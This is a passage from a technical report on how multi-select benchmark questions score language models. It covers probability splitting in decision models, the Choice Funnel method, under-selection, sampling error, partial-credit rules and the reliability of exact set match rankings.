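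More recent evidence comes from decision models, which take a list of choices and return a probability for each instead of writing a reply. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three of them: TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so two correct choices could get 0.5 each, but they usually got unequal probabilities. On lists with several correct choices, the most favoured correct choice got 55 to 74 percentage points more than the least favoured one.

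One question asks which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and the model has to pick the passages that support the answer from a list of ten. The answer requires both the passage with Rubin's date of birth and the one with Sharapova's. All three models gave Rubin's passage a probability above 0.90 and Sharapova's a probability below 0.10.

Sharapova's passage might have seemed less relevant, so Munot also gave the models lists of five identical copies of one correct choice. The content gave no reason to prefer any copy, and an even split would give each 0.2. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for Liquid d1 and Luna, which picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases.

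Selecting every option above a fixed threshold often gives the wrong set, even when the model ranks the options correctly. The models ranked all the correct choices above all the wrong ones in 52% to 85% of the lists. Even in those lists, no single threshold recovered the exact set more than 78% of the time. The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 that TypeSafe's documentation uses as an example. A threshold of 0.25 would leave out Sharapova's passage, although the model may well have ranked it second.

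### Choice Funnel

Xu and colleagues designed Choice Funnel to get complete sets of options from models whose probabilities follow this pattern. It prompts the model for one option at a time instead of reading the whole answer from one set of probabilities.

1. Show the model the question and read the probability it gives to each option letter.
2. Correct these probabilities for the model's preference for certain letters. The researchers estimate the preference by rearranging the options on a tenth of the questions.
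3. Select the option with the highest corrected probability and remove it from the list.
4. Add "None of the above" to the remaining options and ask again.
5. Repeat until the model chooses "None of the above" or a second stopping rule applies.

The correction in step 2 divides each letter's probability by the probability the model usually gives that letter. If a model tends to give A 0.4 and B 0.2 regardless of the options' content, and on this question it gives them 0.5 and 0.3, the corrected values are 1.25 and 1.5. B now ranks above A, although A had the higher original probability.

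The paper describes the second stopping rule in two contradictory ways. In the text, the method stops when the next option's probability falls below a threshold, but in the pseudocode, it stops after adding an option whose probability is above the threshold. The two versions behave very differently because the researchers set the threshold at 90%. On the mammal question, a model might start by giving the dolphin a probability of 0.5, with the rest spread over the bat and the kangaroo. The rule in the text would stop there, while the rule in the pseudocode would continue until one of the remaining options had a probability above 90%.

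The pseudocode is probably what they ran. It fits their explanation that correct options share the probability at first and that the last one left gets most of it. It also fits the results, because a model that used only the rule in the text would select very few options, whereas Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, found 75% of the correct options with the second rule alone. (The text and the pseudocode also disagree on whether "None of the above" is there from the start or only after the first selection.)

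If a model gives one option more than 90% in the first round, the pseudocode stops with only that option, which is always a wrong answer because every question in the benchmark has at least two correct options. The tennis question shows how easily this could happen.

| Model | Threshold on first letter | Yes or no for each option | Choice Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
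| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.7% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2.1% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 8.9% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Choice Funnel had the highest exact match for all seven models. The paper gives the gain over yes-or-no questions as 29.87%, but this figure averages relative gains and excludes the two reasoning models at the bottom of the table. For the other five, average exact match rose from 18.9% to 23.5%, a gain of under 5 percentage points. The method also needed about 64% fewer runs of the model, because it stops before going through every option.

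Most of the improvement comes from asking repeatedly, not from correcting the letter preferences. Phi-3 reached 26.0% without the correction, while the correction alone left it at 1.8%. The "none of the above" option also matters more than the second stopping rule. With Phi-3, adding the second rule raised exact match only from 29.2% to 29.3% and cut recall from 86% to 70%.

Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that models can reliably detect when no correct options remain. BLOOMZ is a counterexample, as it was no better at stopping at the right point than the models that stopped too early. When it could stop only by choosing "None of the above", it found 90% of the correct options, but barely more than half of its selections were correct. Its exact match rate was 12.2%, compared with 20.2% with both stopping rules.

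### Asking about each option separately

Asking a model to answer yes or no for each option can make it switch from selecting too few options to selecting far too many. The most extreme case is DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small reasoning model. With the threshold method, it found 46% of the correct options and got 8.9% of the questions fully right. With yes-or-no questions, it found 90% of the correct options but got only 0.1% of the questions fully right.

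That wasn't because it suddenly recognised options it had missed. The questions had about 9.4 options each, of which 3.6 were correct, or 39%. Of the options the model said yes to, 40% were correct, so its yeses carried almost no information. (A reasoning model normally works through a question before it answers, and reading its first word denies it that chance, so a fairer test might have gone better.)

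The other models mostly gained from the change, and recall rose for six of the seven. Phi-3's recall doubled from 36% to 72%, while its precision fell only from 87% to 78%, so it had been leaving out many correct options that it could recognise when asked directly. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's recall rose from 31% to 82%, but mostly because it answered yes more often, and its precision fell from 78% to 51%.

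This effect is well known in survey research, where people tend to tick fewer items on a "select all that apply" list than they agree with when the same items come as separate yes-or-no questions. One explanation is that people stop looking once they have ticked a few boxes, and another is that they are inclined to say yes when asked directly. Researchers usually can't distinguish the two explanations in a survey about opinions or habits, because there is no answer key to check the extra yeses against. A benchmark has an answer key, and of these two small models, Phi-3 seems closer to the first explanation and Phi-4-mini to the second.

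Humans can also select too few options. The crowd workers on SATA-BENCH selected 0.6 too few on average, even though they had been told that at least two were correct.

Another drawback of separate questions is that each option loses its context. Munot compared the two formats on decision models, choosing the threshold that gave the best exact match in each case.

| Model | Choosing tools: list | Yes/no | Finding passages: list | Yes/no | Human rights cases: list | Yes/no |
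|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 57% | 31% | 62% | 29% | 52% | 44% |
| Liquid d1 | 46% | 38% | 64% | 27% | 48% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 34% | 24% | 49% | 27% | 54% | 38% |

The list did better in eight of the nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. On SATA-BENCH, by contrast, separate questions usually did better than a threshold on the list. The difference was largest for finding passages, where the correct passages often answer the question only as a pair. A model that sees just the passage with Sharapova's date of birth can reasonably say it doesn't answer who is older. Jev gave that passage a 14% chance of supporting the answer and gave Rubin's passage 31%.

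Forcing a yes or no on every option isn't a neutral test of what a model knows. It works best when each option can be judged separately. *MMDM* (2026), a decision-making benchmark, found a similar divide within multi-select questions. All five models did best at choosing tools and skills, where the options are independent, and much worse where options depended on one another or had to form a valid plan. On 523 questions that all five answered from the complete list, the best score was 36.9%.

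### More recent measurements

*TCMQA* has the clearest 2026 figures on over- and under-selection. On its 2,386 questions with several correct answers, the models fall into different groups.

- Qwen2.5-14B, as mentioned, selects about the right number but sometimes picks the wrong options.
- Qwen3.5-2B names 1.84 options on average, when 3.50 are correct. Its precision is 81% and its recall 42%.
- Gemma-3-270M, a very small model, names 0.90, as if every question had a single answer.
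- Gemma-3-12B names 3.82, slightly too many.

The best model got 80% of the single-answer questions right but only 55% of the multi-select questions. The paper argues that exact match understates what a model knows when it selects too few options. That is true in principle, but high precision is weak evidence of knowledge when most options are correct. If questions have five options and an average of 3.5 are correct, picking at random would give an average precision of 70%, not far below Qwen3.5-2B's 81%. Llama 3.1 70B's 90% precision on SATA-BENCH is much stronger evidence, because only about 39% of the options there are correct.

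*MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual arts, reports precision and recall alongside exact match to separate wrong selections from missed ones. Neither measure shows how many options a model selected. A model that replaces a correct option with a wrong one scores lower on both, even though it selected the right number. Reporting the average number of options selected, and the shares of questions with too many and too few, would show directly whether a model tends to select too many or too few.

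The behaviour labels in SPM-Bench, the microscopy benchmark from the previous section, are less useful here, because they can mistake cautious answers for over-selection.

### A response habit or a lack of knowledge

Whether under-selection makes exact set match unfair depends on why a model stops selecting options. It may have a habit unrelated to the subject, such as giving one or two answers to every question. Two models with the same knowledge would then get different scores if only one had this habit, and a developer could raise a model's score by training it to select more options without teaching it anything new about the subject.

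The identical copies are the strongest evidence that such habits exist, since any evidence that the first copy is correct applies equally to the fifth. But decision models, unlike a chat model that writes out "A, C, D", have to divide a fixed amount of probability between the choices. The 21-point gain on SATA-BENCH from disclosing the number of correct options comes from a setting closer to the normal use of these questions, though some of the gain is due to the clue that the number provides.

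The opposing view is that knowing how many options to select is part of knowing the answer. A model that selects only the dolphin and the bat has in effect classified the kangaroo as a non-mammal. Someone who knows which animals are mammals doesn't need to be told that there are three. On this view, the missing option is an ordinary mistake, and disclosing the number of correct options makes the question easier by removing part of what it tests.

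This is convincing for the mammal question, where each option is plainly right or wrong. It is less convincing when the number of correct options depends on a chosen cut-off. For the toxicity questions in SATA-BENCH, a program scored the two halves of each text for insults, threats and so on, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A label counted as correct only if the two scores added up to more than 1.5. A text whose halves both scored 0.7 for insults would not get the label, although many readers would call it insulting. Annotators later reviewed the keys, but a model may still lose the point because its answer doesn't match the cut-off.

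Something similar may explain the biomedical questions, which had the largest shortfall, 1.7 options on average. Their answer keys come from the subject headings that specialists assigned to articles, grouped into 15 broad categories such as "Organisms" and "Phenomena and Processes". A model that understood an article perfectly and had no habit of giving short answers could still select too few options if it applied those categories more sparingly than the specialists did.

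A follow-up test can help decide between the two views for a given model. After the model answers, the evaluator asks it about each option it left out, both correct and wrong, in separate conversations. A model that now accepts the correct options and rejects the wrong ones knew more than its answer showed. If it accepts both kinds about equally often, it didn't know which were correct, and its zero under exact set match was fair. The test only makes sense for options that can be judged on their own, so it would not have worked for the two tennis passages.

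Benchmark authors could also run the questions a second time and tell the model how many options are correct, which would help them find out why it failed. They shouldn't replace the original score with the new one, because disclosing the number makes lucky guesses more likely, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of what the model knows.

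## How reliably exact set match ranks language models

OpenAI's o3 ranked first on SATA-BENCH, getting 41.8% of the questions fully right, while GPT-4.1 got 40.5%. That lead means little if a new set of questions could easily reverse it, or if scoring the same answers by another rule would erase it. Even a lead that survives both changes might not reflect ability, because a model can consistently rank low if it tends to stop after selecting two options, even if it can identify the other correct ones.

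### Sampling error

Under exact set match, each question contributes a 1 or a 0. Suppose a model would match the key on a share p of all the questions that the benchmark could have asked. Its average score is then p. Its average squared score is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance of one question's score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over N independent questions divides the variance by N, which gives a standard error of

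√(p(1 − p)/N).

For o3, with p = 0.418 and N = 1,604, the standard error is 1.23 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.4 points, in each direction.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If the models answered separate samples of questions, the two variances would add, and the interval for the gap would be about ±3.4 points at this level. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and GPT-4 (40.5%, 39.7% and 39.5%) all scored within 2.3 points of o3, so Xu and colleagues' published results don't clearly separate the top four. The fifth model, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7, is 3.9 points behind o3, just outside the margin.

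These margins are too narrow if the questions aren't independent. The threat intelligence part of CyberSOCEval has 588 questions, but they cover only 45 reports, and a model that misreads a report may get several of its questions wrong. With about 13 questions per report and a correlation of 0.1 between scores on the same report, the variance is 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2 times as large. A score of 50% would then have a margin of about ±6 points instead of ±4. (The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration.)

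### Comparing two models on the same questions

Benchmarks normally give every model the same questions, which makes comparisons more precise. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the gap between them. Only the questions that exactly one of them gets right matter. If d is the share of such questions and D is the gap between the two scores, the standard error of the gap is

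√((d − D²)/N).

The next table applies this to o3 and GPT-4, which are 2.3 points apart.

| Share of questions that only one model gets right | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|
| 48% (the models' successes are unrelated) | ±3.4 points |
| 30% | ±2.7 points |
| 20% | ±2.2 points |
| 10% | ±1.5 points |

If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, o3 would be right on about 179 of those questions and GPT-4 on about 142, which would be just enough to separate the models. The published averages don't show how often the models disagreed, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies. A benchmark can solve this by releasing each model's score on each question.

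*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) uses this kind of comparison on single-answer questions. It applies McNemar's test to check whether the questions that only one method gets right are split between the two methods more unevenly than chance would explain. It also corrects for running many tests, which matters for rankings because 20 models form 190 pairs. Without the correction, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all 20 models were equally good.

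Telling closely matched models apart takes a very long test. Even if two models disagree on only 20% of questions, it takes about 7,700 questions before a one-point gap exceeds the margin of error. Examiners have the same difficulty with students near a pass mark. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, simulated single-answer examinations that students should pass if they know at least half the material. A 95% chance of the right verdict took three questions for a student who knew 85% of the material and 370 for one who knew 55%.

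Running the same questions again can also change the scores, especially if the options appear in a different order. When Hanna and Feng rotated the options of MMLU questions, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 55%. Asking the Llama model to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but its answers still changed on 53% of questions. Answers to multi-select questions may be even less stable, because changing the verdict on any one option changes the whole set.

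Suppose the order of the options decides whether a model is right on a fifth of SATA-BENCH's questions, and the model has an even chance of being right on each of them. Its score would then vary by about ±1.1 points around its average between shuffles. Averaging ten shuffles would remove most of that variation, but the total margin of error would shrink only from ±2.4 to ±2.2 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

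### Strong models spread out and weak models bunch together

If a model judges each option correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets an n-option question fully right with probability p^n. On ten-option questions, weak models with per-option accuracies of 60% and 65% would score 0.6% and 1.3%, while strong models at 95% and 97% would score 60% and 74%.

A larger gap isn't necessarily stronger evidence, because scores near 60% also vary more by chance than scores near zero. A fair comparison with per-option scoring has to consider both how quickly each score rises with p and how much it varies. For independent judgements, exact set match gives this fraction of the information that per-option scoring gets from the same questions:

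n × p^(n − 1) × (1 − p)/(1 − p^n).

| Per-option accuracy | Expected exact match, ten options | Rise in exact match per extra point of accuracy | Questions with per-option scoring that are worth 1,000 with exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 40 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1.3 | 300 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.9 | 590 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 6.3 | 790 |
| 97% | 73.7% | 7.6 | 870 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 9.1 | 960 |

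Exact set match spreads out strong models' scores, but it doesn't separate those models any more reliably than per-option scoring would. It loses little information about strong models but nearly all of it about weak ones. A developer comparing small models, or early versions of a large one, would learn very little from a thousand ten-option questions scored this way.

Assuming independence overstates the loss. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably misjudge several options, so ten judgements on one question provide less information than ten judgements on separate questions. If a model always got either every option right or every option wrong, the two rules would give identical scores.

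Per-option accuracy and exact set match can rank models differently because models can spread their errors differently across questions. Suppose one model makes exactly one error on every ten-option question, while another makes no errors on four questions out of five and five errors on the fifth. Both judge 90% of the options correctly, but under exact set match the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%. If every model's errors were independent and equally likely on every option, both rules would rank the models in the same order, because a higher per-option accuracy p would always mean a higher chance p^n of judging all n options correctly.

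### Errors in the answer key

Mislabelled options lower scores more when questions have more options. At the 2% error rate from the earlier examples, only 0.98^10 ≈ 82% of ten-option answer keys are fully correct, so a model that knew every answer would score about 82%.

Where the answer key is wrong about an option, a model can match it only by making the same mistake. If the key has an error rate of e, a model with per-option accuracy p agrees with it on an option with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With ten options per question and an error rate of 2%, a model with 95% per-option accuracy would score 49% instead of 60%, and one with 97% would score 61% instead of 74%. Random errors in the key leave the two models in the right order but shrink the gap between them from 14 points to 11.

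Errors in the answer keys can distort the ranking more when some models share them. If a language model wrote the keys, another model with the same misconceptions could match the faulty keys and rank above a model that knows the subject better. On the benchmark with 82% correct keys, any true score above 82% would mean that the model was reproducing some of the errors.

SPM-Bench, the microscopy benchmark, offers a rough check on whether models benefit from sharing mistakes with the answer key, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and keys. If the benefit were large, that model should have done well. It matched only 52.6% of the keys, ranking 13th of the 17 models in Xiao and colleagues' table. But it had expert text from the source papers when it wrote the questions, and another model's criticism led to revisions, so the final keys may contain few of its own mistakes.

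### The same answers under different rules

On single-answer questions, changing the points for right and wrong answers can't change the ranking, as long as everyone answers every question and a right answer still earns more than a wrong one. Each question has only two outcomes, so the total depends only on how many answers are right. Pink and colleagues confirmed this for three scoring rules, two of which deduct points for wrong answers. The same simulated students passed under all three rules once the pass marks were adjusted to match.

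Partial credit on multi-select questions is different because an imperfect answer can earn one of many scores. Kendall's tau is one way to measure how much the order of the models changes. It takes the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order and subtracts the share they put in opposite orders. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

The following values come from the published averages for the 20 SATA-BENCH models that wrote out their answers. They exclude the seven small models because the researchers read those models' answers from letter probabilities.

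| Measure compared with exact match | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.85 |
| Count accuracy | 0.76 |
| Recall | 0.68 |
| Precision | −0.38 |

The Jaccard index and exact match put 176 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order. No model moves more than three places, but o3 drops from first on exact match to fourth on the Jaccard index, where GPT-4.1 comes first. In 13 of the 14 pairs that change order, the two models' exact-match scores are too close for an unpaired comparison to separate them.

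Ranking the models by precision gives a very different order. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B tie for the highest precision, at 89.6%, but have the two lowest exact-match scores of the 20 models. Both tend to select too few options, which keeps precision high but rarely produces a complete set. Precision would be a poor replacement for exact match because a model can raise it by selecting only the option it rates most likely to be correct.

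The agreement between rankings also depends on which models are compared. The seven small models score below all the others on both exact match and the Jaccard index. Including them raises tau from 0.85 to 0.92 but does not make the order of the top models any clearer.

### Which models move on SPM-Bench

The table in SPM-Bench gives exact match and the penalised F1, which deducts more for wrong selections than for missing ones. Kendall's tau between the two scores is also about 0.85, after allowing for one tie.

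| Model | Rank by exact match | Rank by penalised F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-plus | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 (tied) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 17 |

Ten pairs of models change order, and five of those changes come from GPT-5.5 dropping to last place. It matched 54.6% of the keys, but its penalised F1 was only 0.594, so its imperfect answers earned an average of about 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had the lowest exact-match score, but its imperfect answers averaged about 0.38. Many of GPT-5.5's replies may have been missing or unreadable and earned nothing, which might also explain why it scored 15 points below the older GPT-5.1 on exact match. The published averages can't confirm this, but anyone rerunning the test should check for empty replies before concluding that GPT-5.5 is bad at microscopy.

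The other five changes all involve Claude models whose penalised scores appear to be wrong. The averages for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are higher than the scoring formula allows, as the section on partial credit showed. The average for Opus 4.6 is also slightly too high. On a six-option question, the best imperfect answer leaves out one of six correct options and earns 0.545. To reach its published average, Opus 4.6 would have needed to average about 0.549 on the questions it didn't get fully right.

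This leaves no trustworthy evidence that the penalised rule changes the order of SPM-Bench's models, apart from GPT-5.5. The correct scores might still show some changes, since a rule that treats wrong selections differently from omissions can swap two models if one tends to select wrong options and the other tends to omit right ones.

Xiao and colleagues report their exact-match results inconsistently. They refer to 18 models, but their full table has 17 rows. They give a range of 0.43 to 0.79 in the text, although Qwen3.5-plus scores 0.832 in the table. They also name three fields in which Opus 4.7 excels, with scores between 0.71 and 0.73, yet its overall score is 0.793. An overall average can't be higher than the best field score, so either these figures come from different runs or at least one is wrong. The 3.9-point lead of Qwen3.5-plus over Opus 4.7 is well outside sampling error on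 2,703 questions, so the paper's errors are a better reason to doubt that lead than chance is.

### Reliability coefficients from examinations

Educational researchers usually measure a test's repeatability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the others. A value near 1 means that another test of the same kind would probably rank the same people similarly, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly chance.

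The largest comparison in this report of all-or-nothing grading with partial credit is by Lahner, Lorwald and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple true-false items*. They rescored 998 four-statement multiple true-false questions from 37 medical examinations, which also contained 2,163 single-answer questions.

| Format and rule | Cronbach's alpha | Questions needed for an alpha of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple true-false, all-or-nothing | 0.70 | 103 |
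| Multiple true-false, half-point | 0.75 | 75 |
| Multiple true-false, per-option | 0.75 | 74 |
| Single-answer | 0.72 | 87 |

All-or-nothing grading needed 39% more questions than per-option scoring to reach the same reliability. Students judged 82% of the statements correctly, and with n = 4 and p = 0.82, the independence formula predicts that exact set match retains 72% of the information and so needs 38% more questions. The match is this close partly by luck, since real students differ in ability and their judgements aren't independent, but it suggests that the formula describes the main source of the loss.

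All-or-nothing scores were also slightly less repeatable than scores on ordinary single-answer questions, even though all-or-nothing grading makes a lucky answer much less likely. The two formats covered different questions, so this doesn't prove that the grading rule caused the difference.

Other studies mostly favour partial credit. *Pick-N multiple choice-exams* (Bauer, Holzer and colleagues, 2011) rescored 180 questions from six examinations taken by 1,255 medical students. Both partial-credit rules gave better results than all-or-nothing grading, and half-point scoring was slightly more reliable than credit for each correct option. However, students in a Pick-N examination know how many options to choose. *A comparison of scoring algorithms for multiple answer MC-exams* (2005) tested three rules on 420 students' answers to 30 questions with up to 15 options each, which is closer to the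 long lists in some benchmarks. Half-point scoring again had the highest internal consistency.

Scoring that credits partial knowledge may also be more reliable outside multi-select questions. In an experiment that controlled how much partial information people had, *Alternative response and scoring methods for multiple-choice items* (1978) found that scoring people's probabilities or rankings of the options was more reliable than scoring their answers as right or wrong.

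The evidence isn't unanimous. *A brief report on a comparison of six scoring methods* (1993) found too little evidence to prefer any of six rules for ranking people on multiple true-false questions. Doğan and Karakaya (2025), in *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring*, tested eight rules on Turkish eighth-graders. All-or-nothing grading had the lowest reliability in both mathematics (0.80, against 0.81–0.84 for the other rules) and Turkish (0.70, against 0.72–0.78). They found no significant difference between the highest and lowest values. But they used an unpaired test, which treated the two sets of scores as if they came from separate groups of students, even though both rules had scored the same answers. This makes a real difference harder to detect.

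### How far the coefficients apply to models

Exact set match should lose information about language models too, because it turns several judgements into a single 1 or 0. The size of the loss in medical examinations doesn't carry over directly, because those students were judging lists of four statements and got about half the questions fully right. The scores would lose far more information for weak models on lists of ten or fifteen options, and less for very strong models.

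Reliability also depends on which models are compared. A test that reliably separates strong models from weak ones can be almost useless for picking the best. The 20 SATA-BENCH models that wrote out their answers have exact-match scores from 18% to 42%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Sampling error is about 1.2 points, so it accounts for less than 3% of the variance in scores, and the ranking's estimated reliability is about 0.97. But the top four models' scores differ by less than sampling error would produce if each model answered a separate sample of questions.

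Benchmarks also tend to have many more questions than examinations. Designers can add questions to make up for the information lost by exact set match, which is often easier with models than with students. This works well for models that score between 40% and 90%, but for models near zero the number of extra questions soon becomes impractical. For example, with ten options and 60% per-option accuracy, exact set match would need about 25 times as many questions as per-option scoring.

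### Information in wrong answers

Wrong answers can also help to rank models. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information accuracy scores discard by ignoring which wrong option a model prefers on single-answer questions. The study collected the probabilities that 189 models gave to the options of 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks.

Their method extends the nominal response model, a statistical model from 1972 that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each option k two numbers, a_k and c_k. The probability of choosing option k is proportional to exp(a_k θ + c_k), where c_k describes how attractive the option is in general and a_k describes how its appeal changes with ability.

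Suppose a question has a correct option with a = 1, a plausible wrong one with a = 0 and a silly wrong one with a = −1, and c = 0 for all three. A weak model with θ = −1 chooses the silly option 67% of the time and the plausible one 24% of the time. A strong model with θ = 1 also chooses the plausible option 24% of the time, but it chooses the silly one only 9% of the time. Ordinary accuracy gives both mistakes the same score, although choosing the silly option is much stronger evidence of low ability.

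Fei and colleagues added terms for each model's confidence, its preference for certain positions and its guessing on hard questions. They found that knowing which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the information from each question. They recovered nearly the same ranking of abilities from the wrong responses alone as from all the data (rank correlation 0.94).

A set of 41 well-chosen questions also closely reproduced the ranking from all 31,554, with a Kendall's tau of 0.85. It still reversed about 7% of the pairs among the 189 models, or roughly 1,300. The models ranged from 70 million to 235 billion parameters, so many pairs were easy to order.

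A five-option multi-select question has 31 possible wrong answers, including the empty one, so exact set match may discard even more. The method would need changes to work on such questions because it relies on the probability of the first answer letter, which is a poor guide to the full set.

### Whether the order reflects ability

A consistent answering tendency can make a ranking repeatable even if the ranking is wrong. Suppose two models can identify every correct option on the same half of the questions, but one leaves out a correct option on a fifth of those. It scores 40%, and the other scores 50%. On 1,604 questions, that gap is much larger than sampling error, and new questions would reproduce it. Cronbach's alpha can't detect the problem because any stable difference between test-takers raises it, including a difference in how many options they select.

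Something like this may have happened on SATA-BENCH. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 36.5%, ahead of the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 32.2%, and the gap is too large to be sampling error. Xu and colleagues point out that newer and larger models usually do better on single-answer benchmarks such as MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher precision (87.6% against 84.6%) but lower recall (75.3% against 78.8%). It may have had a higher threshold for selecting options, or it may have been worse at recognising correct ones, and the averages don't show which.

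The order also depends on the mix of subjects. DeepSeek R1 came 16th overall but first on the biomedical questions, while o3 led on news and events, GPT-4.1 on reading comprehension, and Claude 3.7 on toxic text and EU laws. These parts have only 202 to 328 questions each, so the margin of error on a score can be up to about ±7 points in the smallest part. Some of those first places may be luck, but a benchmark with more biomedical questions could well produce a different overall order.

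To find out whether one scoring rule measures ability better than another, researchers need an outside standard. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tries this for single-answer questions, with 31 models and six alternatives to ordinary accuracy:

- deducting points for wrong answers but letting the model abstain
- having the model list the options it believes are wrong
- the same elimination task with points deducted for ruling out the correct option
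- asking for one of three confidence levels
- asking for a probability for each option
- telling the model when it is wrong and letting it try again.

As a control, the researchers also reworded the ordinary prompt, since a new scoring scheme is of little interest if it changes the rankings no more than rewording does. Abstention and confidence levels gave rankings close to those from ordinary accuracy. Probabilities for each option, repeated attempts and both kinds of elimination changed the rankings more than rewording did.

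Of these schemes, elimination is the closest to a multi-select question, because the model's answer is a set. In the version without deductions, the score is the share of wrong options that the model rules out, or zero if it rules out the correct one. This works like subset credit, but it counts wrong options instead of correct ones. However, each scheme also changes the instructions, so a model's rank may change because the model behaves differently. The comparisons on SATA-BENCH and SPM-Bench above avoid this problem because they apply different rules to the same answers.

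The outside standard was LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' replies. Repeated attempts often predicted the site's ranking best, and did so better than ordinary accuracy. The ability estimates by Fei and colleagues also agreed closely with the Arena ranking (rank correlation 0.92). But users may vote for a reply because they like its style, so agreement with their votes doesn't show that a score measures knowledge. Neither study tested exact set match. A more direct test for a multi-select benchmark would be to have models answer the same questions in their own words, have experts mark the answers, and see which scoring rule's ranking is closest to the one from the experts' marks.
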